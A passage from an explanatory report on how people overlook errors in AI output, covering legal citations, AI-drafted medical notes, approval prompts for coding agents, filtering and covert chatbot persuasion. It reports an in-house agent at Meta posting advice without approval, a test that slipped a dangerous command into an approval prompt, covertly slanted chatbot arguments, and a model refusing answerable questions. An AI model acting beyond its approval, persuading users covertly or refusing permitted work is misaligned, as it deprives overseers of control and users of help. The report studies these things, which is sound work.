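Like the survey of knowledge workers, this one relies on self-reports, so it can't show how many flaws respondents miss. It also was not designed to estimate how common these habits are among developers in general. Asking a model instead of a colleague may remove a chance to catch an error, since the colleague might have questioned the whole approach, but the survey didn't measure whether that happens.

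None of this evidence traces a flaw from a model's suggestion to a break-in. A company that suffers an attack may not know who or what wrote the vulnerable line, and people wrote insecure code long before they had models. The published record would look much the same whether the harm was large or small. Damage is easier to trace to the model when an agent changes a live system directly.

### Why invented citations dominate the record

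An invented citation is unusually easy to prove, because anyone can check whether the case exists and opposing lawyers have a strong motive to do so. It is also a sign of AI use, since few people would make up a court case and give it a page number. But when a model misreads a statute, the mistake looks like one a tired lawyer could make, so a judge who spots it has no reason to record it as an AI error.

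A brief that cites only real cases can be just as misleading as one that cites invented cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but he had misdescribed them. His correction removed the quotation marks, which took far less work than rereading the cases, and left the false descriptions in place. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The judge fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm.

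Zhao and colleagues think that real references that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones. They also expect hallucinations to be more common in legal filings, government reports and clinical notes than in science, because those fields have fewer checks. Both claims are plausible, but they measured neither. People also misuse sources without AI. Earlier reviews cited in the *Lancet* audit found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. To measure how much models have added to the problem, researchers would need to compare AI-assisted work with similar work that people did alone.

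Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court discussed the AI material and found or implied that someone had relied on it, with a few exceptions for rulings by judges. It therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that a judge ignored, or that appeared in disputes settled before a court discussed them. Counts for the same country can differ for similar reasons. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by October. Bot Mutiny reports that a search of published judgments found at least 25 in England and Wales for 2026.

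Even a complete count would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Recorded cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. The rate fell by 59% if the number of AI-assisted filings doubled over the same period, but it may not have fallen if judges grew tired of writing about the problem.

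## What changes when the model is built into other systems?

A lawyer who opens ChatGPT knows she is consulting a language model. A doctor answering messages from patients may instead find a reply already drafted in the message box of software she has used for years. A model wrote that draft as one component of an integrated system, meaning a product or workflow that also includes other software, people and records. Integration saves copying and pasting, but it also affects who sees an error and how long they have to catch it.

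### How an error gets through

When a model is built into another system, people often get output they didn't ask for. Shaw and Nave's participants could solve a puzzle without opening the chat window, but a doctor whose reply box already contains a model's draft doesn't have that choice. She starts by judging an answer instead of thinking of one, and sending the draft takes less effort than replacing it.

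As output moves between people and programs, it can also stop being marked as a model's work. Suppose a model writes up a consultation and records that the patient has diabetes, when only his father does. The doctor overlooks the mistake and signs the note. A month later, a specialist sees the diagnosis under a colleague's name, and a program that summarises the record copies it into a referral letter. The specialist has no reason to doubt it as much as she would a chatbot's answer. The diagnosis now looks better supported because it appears in two documents.

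People in such a chain also rely on each other. The specialist assumes the doctor read the note before signing it, while the doctor may assume the hospital tested the software. People also feel less responsible for a task when others share it, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This may have played a part in the Georgia murder case, where a prosecutor, her office and a judge all let invented citations through.

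Errors do harm sooner when the output is an action. An agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps) can delete the wrong folder as soon as it runs a command. Many agents therefore ask a person to approve the next action. If the person clicks "yes" without reading the request, there may be no later chance to catch a mistake.

### When a second reviewer relaxes

Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 errors, and two people review every draft, one after the other. Each catches 60% of the errors that reach her. The first reviewer misses 40, the second catches 24 of those, and 16 get through. If the second reviewer relaxes because she knows a colleague has already checked, and catches only 30%, 28 get through.

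The second reviewer is still useful, since 40 errors would have got through without her. But the first reviewer may relax too, because she knows somebody will check after her. If both catch 30%, 49 errors get through, more than with one careful reviewer. With these numbers, two equally relaxed reviewers do worse than one careful one whenever each catches less than about 37%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose half the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they miss about 25 errors instead of 16, and nearly all of those are subtle. A firm that multiplied its reviewers' individual miss rates would think its process was safer than it is.

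### Drafted replies to patients

In a simulation published in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

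Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged it.

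At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the draft.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That fits the older experiments on automation, but the study had no comparison group that saw more errors, so it can't confirm the explanation. Every physician worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the signs of ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

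Healthcare staff often ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used software logs to track 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. This figure presumably covers only messages that got a reply. The system drafted a reply to every message, but nobody answered 80% of them, so using 19.4% of all drafts would mean that staff used a draft for nearly every message they answered.

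The two studies are compatible. If staff use 19.4% of drafts and miss two thirds of the errors in those, about 13% of faulty drafts reach patients, compared with 67% if they used every draft. This assumes that staff are as likely to use a faulty draft as a sound one, which is probably too pessimistic. But staff may leave a draft unused without finding a mistake in it. Physicians in New York preferred shorter drafts, so they may have rejected some accurate ones for being too long.

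Low use may not last either. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The trials in working clinics showed low adoption, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. Better drafts would give clinicians fewer reasons to ignore them, and would put the clinicians in much the same position as Biro's physicians.

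### Drafted clinical notes

Clinicians also edit most of the notes that AI writes from recordings of consultations. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used such a tool for two months in 2024. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

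The physicians also rated 356 drafts from their own consultations. They found no errors worth recording in 68% of them, so leaving 14.9% unchanged doesn't suggest carelessness. However, 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not in the treatment plan.

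If serious errors were as common in the unchanged notes as in the rated drafts, about one note in 125 would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The real figure could be lower, because physicians may have left notes unchanged after reading them and finding nothing wrong. It could also be higher, because the ratings include only errors that physicians noticed.

Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes suggest that they change medical content as well as wording. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while only about 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one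 pump" to 500 mg. The sample included only edited notes, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors remained in notes that nobody edited.

Clinicians who edit AI-written notes may be better at adding missing information than at removing false information. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 AI-written notes and deleted 2,274. The median note lost no words. The drafts may have left out a lot and invented little, or doctors may have added what they remembered from the consultation without checking each sentence of the draft.

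Some evidence suggests that human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of tools that write notes from speech, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent. A missing symptom may therefore be harder to catch than a misheard word.

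Counting the edits made to AI-drafted notes doesn't show what share of the errors were caught. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch the errors in the AI-drafted notes they sign. Most research on these tools has measured time saved and workload instead.

### Approving an agent's actions

Approval prompts require users to make many quick decisions, often about commands that are hard to read. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

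The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve commands without reading them. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. The rejected plans are also an imperfect comparison, since users can reject a safe plan because it is a poor way to do the job. Still, the contrast shows that many users are willing to disagree with the agent when it presents something they can judge.

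In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, a research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue from earlier prompts can't be the main reason for the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Each tester saw only one such command, so the drop from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Still, people also became less vigilant over time in the older flight simulations.

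The setting was artificial. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do real damage. A developer connected to a company's customer database might check commands more carefully.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to want an independent replication. It benefits if customers let its agents run longer, and it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check by default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real", but he has not tested it.

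In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because some actions leave no trace in it. For example, an agent could read a file of passwords while fixing a bug, and the corrected code would look the same. About a fifth of the developers said they often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without closely reviewing the request.

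Higher stakes didn't appear to make developers more careful. Those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. So did people who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might hear about more incidents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and developers who know more about security may also be more honest about their habits.

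Prompts may also fail because they don't tell people what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script to run.

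People seem to do better when a prompt describes a familiar consequence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones.

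Another group set standing rules in advance, but mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. They blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Both groups did much better than Anthropic's testers, but an unrequested purchase is easier to recognise than a dangerous command, and 18 actions are too few to cause much fatigue.

### Do experienced users check less, or check better?

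Experienced users let agents do more without asking for approval. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, covered millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

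Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach could be a better use of attention, because a developer who isn't answering dozens of prompts has more time to notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem. Most of the actions were also low-risk and reversible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

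Records of real coding sessions also show that people stay involved. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. Only 59% of the code that agents produced made it into the developers' saved changes. These developers were early adopters who chose to make their sessions public, so they may have been more attentive than most.

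However, people seem to object mostly when an agent does something they don't want, which is different from noticing that an action is dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent asked for permission, and were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access.

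Interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when an action is quick and irreversible. A developer can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong program and restore the old version, but she can't recall an email it has already sent. In Anthropic's data from businesses and developers who build on its models, people also had some form of oversight over fewer actions in complex tasks (67%) than in simple ones (87%).

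The evidence therefore suggests that experienced users engage less with an agent's individual actions but target their engagement with its results better. Anthropic's study can't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because it measured how often people interrupted the agent, not how many of its errors they stopped. The new and experienced users may also have differed from the start, since people who distrusted the agent are less likely to have reached 750 sessions. Following the same users over time would deal with that problem.

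### An agent's advice at Meta

In March 2026 an agent's advice led to a serious security alert at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*.

The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For about two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled", according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

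The agent had not changed any settings itself. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the agent's answer had known better or done other checks. That may be true, but it puts the responsibility on one employee. The company had also built an agent that could post without approval, and its systems let one person's mistake expose the data.

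The answer still carried a disclaimer, and the employee's reply showed that they knew it came from a bot, but that evidently wasn't enough to prompt an adequate check. The setting may have made the advice more persuasive, since people normally go to such a forum for answers from knowledgeable colleagues. The employee might also have assumed that the engineer who ran the agent had read its answer, though the public accounts don't say so.

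A human colleague could have given the same bad advice. The incident shows how unchecked text can lead to a change in a live system, but one case isn't enough to tell whether advice from agents causes such problems more often than advice from people.

### When many institutions use the same model

A model can also make the same mistake in many places at once. Medical Economics reports that more than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their messages. Many of the drafting tools that researchers have studied in working clinics ran inside software from one company, Epic, and often used GPT-4. A model whose training data includes old vaccination guidance may give outdated advice to patients of every clinic that uses it.

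Suppose 100 clinics each ask a model the same question, and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. If they use unrelated models, one clinic gets a wrong answer on average, and more than five almost never do. If they all use the same model and it always answers the same way, the average is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no clinic gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

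Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because institutions add their own instructions and records to a shared model. With n clinics, an error rate of p and a correlation of ρ between any two clinics' errors, the spread in the number of wrong clinics is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

For the 100 clinics, this is about 1 if their errors are unrelated, 4.5 if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and 10 if it is 1. Even a weak correlation makes a large cluster of errors much more likely.

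Errors can do more harm when many systems share them. A patient who doubts one clinic's advice can ask another, but the second opinion helps little if both came from the same model. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, she can apply to others, but they may reject her too if they screen applications with the same model. Buying from different vendors may not solve this, since their products can run on the same model.

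A shared model also has advantages. Its developer can correct a mistake once for everybody, and more users have a chance to find it. If each of 100 clinics independently had a 5% chance of noticing a shared error, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 99.4%. With 10 clinics, it would be 40%.

But noticing an error protects other clinics only if somebody reports it and the developer acts. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, five physicians flagged the draft that mistook ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. If they had worked at different clinics and only corrected their own replies, the other 15 physicians' patients would still have received the wrong advice.

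## What changes when a model filters what people see?

A doctor who reads a drafted reply may notice its mistakes because they are in the text in front of her. When a model filters information, it selects, ranks, removes or summarises material before the user sees it. The user can't see some of its mistakes, such as leaving out a relevant document, so she has no chance to question them. An error of omission occurs when harm results from something the user wasn't shown or alerted to.

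### Four kinds of filtering

Suppose a patient searches for whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Her search engine may give her one generated answer instead of a list of results. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how people used to read one or more pages and find the information themselves, whereas an assistant now combines the pages into an answer. If one page warned about kidney damage and the model left the warning out, the answer would still seem complete. With a list, the patient might have noticed that two pages disagreed.

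Ranking keeps every page available but puts some first. If a page with a warning is ranked fortieth, a reader could scroll down to it but has no reason to.

A model can also remove material that it classifies as unsafe or unreliable. A forum's filter against medical rumours might delete a true account from somebody who fell ill after combining two drugs. A chatbot's refusal to answer is more visible, because a patient who asks about the drugs knows that she didn't get the information she wanted.

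In professional screening, a model sorts documents or people for someone who will act on the result. The manufacturer of the tablets might use one to choose which of thousands of patient reports its safety staff read. Lawyers can screen documents for a lawsuit this way, and employers can screen job applications. The people a mistake harms most often don't know the filter exists.

Even without a language model, people rarely see everything. Search engines have always ranked pages, and tired lawyers overlook documents. The useful comparison is therefore between what people see with the model and what they would have seen without it.

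### Why checking the results doesn't reveal what is missing

Suppose a law firm has 10,000 documents, of which 200 are relevant to a case. A model returns 200 documents, and 180 of them are relevant. A lawyer reads all 200 and throws out the 20 irrelevant ones. Nothing she reads points to the 20 relevant documents that the model missed. The model made 40 errors and she caught 20, so her detection rate is 50%, even though she caught every error in the documents she saw.

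She can tell from reading the 200 results that 90% of them are relevant, but not what share of the relevant documents the model found, which is also 90%. If the collection had contained 1,000 relevant documents, the same results would have looked just as good to her, but the model would have found only 18% of what she needed.

To find a missed document, she has to search the 9,800 that the model discarded, where only about one in 490 is relevant. If she reads n of them at random, the chance that she finds none of the 20 is roughly

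(1 − n ÷ 9,800)^20

To be 95% confident of finding at least one missed document, she would have to read about 1,360 documents, nearly seven times as many as the model gave her. At a minute each, that would take about 23 hours, compared with a little over three hours for the model's results.

Even then she wouldn't know how many are missing. A sample of 1,360 contains about three of the 20 on average. If she found three, her best estimate would be that the model had missed about 22 documents, but the true number could plausibly be from 6 to 60. So the model might have found anywhere from 75% to 97% of the relevant documents.

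Some checks take less work, but they have weaknesses too. If the model scores each document, the lawyer can read those that scored just below the cutoff, though she won't find a document that the model misunderstood completely. She can also mix in 50 documents that she already knows are relevant and count how many the model returns. A model that finds 90% of relevant documents should return about 45. This works only if those 50 resemble the relevant documents she hasn't seen.

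A model that finds 90% of the relevant documents could easily do better than a team of lawyers reading everything. People often overlook rare items, as the data-labelling study found, and in this example only one document in 50 is relevant. The firm can find out which does better by giving both the same test collection, but not by looking only at the model's results.

Employers have a similar problem with job applicants. Suppose a model rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a manager interviews the other 100 and is impressed. She would be just as impressed if 50 of the rejected applicants were better. She eventually learns which hires were mistakes, but never how the rejected applicants would have done. Each good shortlist makes her trust the model more, even though it gives her no evidence about the rejections. Like the accountant whose clients bore most of the loss from her errors, the manager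 has less reason to pay for a check because the rejected applicants bear much of the loss.

### One answer in place of a list

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, compared generated answers with ordinary search. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people to choose cars for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants compared two SUVs and picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, while others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that replied in a few sentences.

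The first four comparisons were easy for the model. The researchers chose the last one because the model tended to get it wrong by mixing up two figures for the same car, its cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats down.

| | Ordinary search | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last task | 93% | 47% |

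The small difference on the easy tasks could be due to chance. On the last task, the model gave a wrong answer to 27 of the 51 people who used it, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them went back to ask about a particular car or measurement. The other 24 received accurate information, and all of them chose the right car.

People avoided wrong answers mostly because of how they had asked. Of the 30 who searched only once, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of these had pasted in the whole question. The 11 who searched four or more times got accurate replies every time. They had seen no wrong answers to make them suspicious, so they may have searched more because they preferred small questions. Afterwards, people who had used the model rated its results as reliable as the other group rated ordinary search results.

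Generated answers can still be worth using despite these results. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and each wrong answer lowers accuracy by 46 points, people lose about 2.3 points of accuracy overall and save half their time. Many shoppers would accept that, but a patient checking whether two drugs are safe together probably shouldn't.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the 47% depends on a question that the researchers chose because they expected it to cause problems. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* has a similar limitation. When its participants saw an answer without sources or an explanation, they agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. Most people had got these questions wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers probably matched what many participants already believed. Neither experiment measures how often today's search answers mislead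 people.

### Do citations help?

Participants who rated the car-search tool low on reliability complained that it cited no sources. Citations should help in principle, because readers can open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how citations affect trust in a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read search results on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Some were told that AI had generated the text, while others saw the same text as an ordinary search result.

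On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it. This is more evidence that people don't believe everything a model produces. But adding references raised their trust, and it rose just as much when the references were invented or the links were broken.

References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results. But if many people had opened the links and thought about what they found, the broken links should have raised trust less. People who trusted the AI results more tended to click more but spend less time evaluating them. Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share rather than decisions, and the topics were public controversies on which many people already had opinions.

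Even perfect citations only help readers check what the answer contains. A patient who opens all three pages cited under her answer can confirm that they support it, but she still won't learn about a fourth page that contradicts them.

How often people see AI answers in search results depends on what they ask and how they phrase it. Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries. AI answers appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions and 16% of those phrased as statements. They also appeared for 51% of health queries, compared with 5% of shopping queries.

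Generated answers could eventually reduce the sources available to check them against. Sadeddine and colleagues point out that if people stop visiting websites, publishers lose advertising income and donations and may stop producing new material. This outcome is a projection, and payments from AI companies to publishers might prevent it.

### When labels on some items make the rest look true

A filter can also change how people judge the items it leaves alone. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this with warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so a headline without a warning may be true or may simply be unchecked. If readers take the missing warning as a sign of approval, labelling some false headlines makes the unlabelled ones more believable.

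It can be logical to trust a headline more because it has no warning label. Suppose a reader expects half of 100 headlines to be false. Fact-checkers examine 40 of them and correctly label the 20 that are false. Of the 80 headlines without a label, 50 are true, so the reader should now think that each has a 62.5% chance of being true, up from 50%. She is right on average, but she also has more faith in the 30 false headlines that nobody checked.

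If the fact-checkers also label the true headlines they examine, 60 headlines remain unlabelled and 30 of those are true. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true goes back to 50%, because a missing label now means only that nobody has checked it.

In one of two experiments, Pennycook and colleagues asked 5,271 people to rate the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. In the same group, the average for false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229, an increase about a third as large as the fall. Of the participants who answered a question about the headlines without warnings, 21.5% thought that somebody had verified them.

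The effect was larger in the other experiment, where 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines. Three quarters of the false headlines had "FALSE" stamped across them.

| False headlines | Share that people would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| No labels on any headline | 29.8% |
| Stamped "FALSE" | 16.1% |
| Unstamped, while others had stamps | 36.2% |

When the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, the increase for unstamped headlines became a slight decrease, as expected.

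The warnings still did more good than harm. With three quarters of the false headlines stamped, people would have shared about 21% of all false headlines, down from about 30%. Stamping fewer than about a third would have increased the sharing of false headlines if the two effects had stayed the same size, but they probably wouldn't have, because participants knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. A missing stamp would mean much less to someone who knew that fact-checkers had examined only 5%, though readers of a real website seldom know the figure.

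People also draw this kind of inference when it makes no sense. A label that identifies an image as AI-generated describes how the image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and Europe to judge claims in social media posts. Some participants saw labels on the AI-generated images, and others saw the images without labels.

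The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims that came with AI-generated images. They rejected 84.9% of those claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels on some posts became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

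A model that removes unreliable items could have the same effect as one that labels them. An analyst who knows that her company's software screens out unreliable reports might treat every report she receives as approved. If she doesn't know about the filter, she can't infer anything from it. This idea is extrapolated from studies of headlines and images, and nobody appears to have tested it with a model that removes items.

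### Does a refusal make other answers look safe?

Similarly, refusals may make a chatbot's other answers seem safer than they are. Someone who has seen a chatbot refuse to discuss how to make a poison may assume that it would also refuse to recommend a dangerous diet.

In the experiment closest to this question, people rated an AI system's answers as equally accurate whether it refused some questions or none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with the system's responses. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and half of the answers it gave were false. How often it refused and whether it gave a reason made no difference to the ratings.

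The study's design may explain part of this result. The researchers spread the refusals evenly across the questions, so the system was no more likely to refuse a question it would have got wrong. Half of its remaining answers were false however often it refused. Participants who noticed some of the false answers had good reason to conclude that the refusals weren't a sign that the other answers were reliable. If a system refused mainly when it was likely to be wrong, its remaining answers would be more accurate, and people might learn to trust them more.

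The experiment also tested refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when the system said it couldn't find enough relevant information. A safety refusal suggests somebody has thought about what the system should not say, so it is closer to the fact-checker's warning. No direct test of safety refusals appears to exist. Such a test would need to show people the same unsafe advice from a chatbot that had earlier refused a dangerous request and from one that had not.

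Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Explaining the refusals made them more acceptable when there were two, but not significantly more when there were four. Developers who adjust their models to match users' ratings therefore have some incentive to make the models guess rather than refuse.

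But a model can also refuse too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate when it answered, but refused more than half of the questions it could have answered. Such a refusal is also an omission, although the user can at least look elsewhere.

### Can a model quietly change people's opinions?

The examples so far involve accidental omissions, but a company could also slant its model's answers deliberately. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed quickly, but a company might slant answers more subtly by favouring certain arguments, in the hope that nobody would notice.

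*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three US states. The researchers built a chatbot service and paid people to use it, starting with four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used the same chatbot without the slant, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

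Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be chance. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

One reason is that people rarely saw the covert arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so to increase exposure the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service for everyone.

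The covert arguments that people did receive were also weak. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the subject received more than twice as many as those with few openings, but they didn't change their minds any more than the others did. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily shift opinion by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. Compared with people who used the unslanted chatbot, those who used the slanted one rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

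The eight-week experiment is weaker evidence about filtering, because the chatbot added arguments rather than leaving any out. It also had to wait for a chance to raise them, whereas a filter affects an answer as soon as somebody asks for it. Another part of the study comes closer to that situation. Before the eight weeks began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it more positively to some and gave others a balanced account of its pros and cons. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

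A slanted answer may therefore matter much more when people have raised the subject themselves. People rarely bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026. Health questions are a bigger concern if they are more common, because a patient who asks about a drug has already raised the subject.

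The study could overstate or understate the chatbot's influence. Paying people to chat probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more wary.

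Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders can detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every month and look for changes in its answers. To detect an omission, they would also need their own list of what a full answer should contain. They could write such lists for a few hundred common questions about medicines or voting, but those lists wouldn't cover a patient's question about her own combination of drugs.

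## Do people lose the ability to catch errors?

People may miss a model's error because they didn't look for it or because they looked and didn't recognise it. Unwillingness to check is easier to fix, because incentives can't quickly give people an ability they have lost or never had. In the puzzle experiments, people rejected more wrong answers when Shaw and Nave gave them money and feedback, so some of them had the ability to do better all along.

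### How less practice leads to less checking

In the earlier example with a 4% error rate, each of the accountant's checks cost £10 and saved £16 on average, because she caught 80% of errors. If she is out of practice and catches only 40%, a check saves £8 on average, less than it costs, so she stops checking and gets even less practice.

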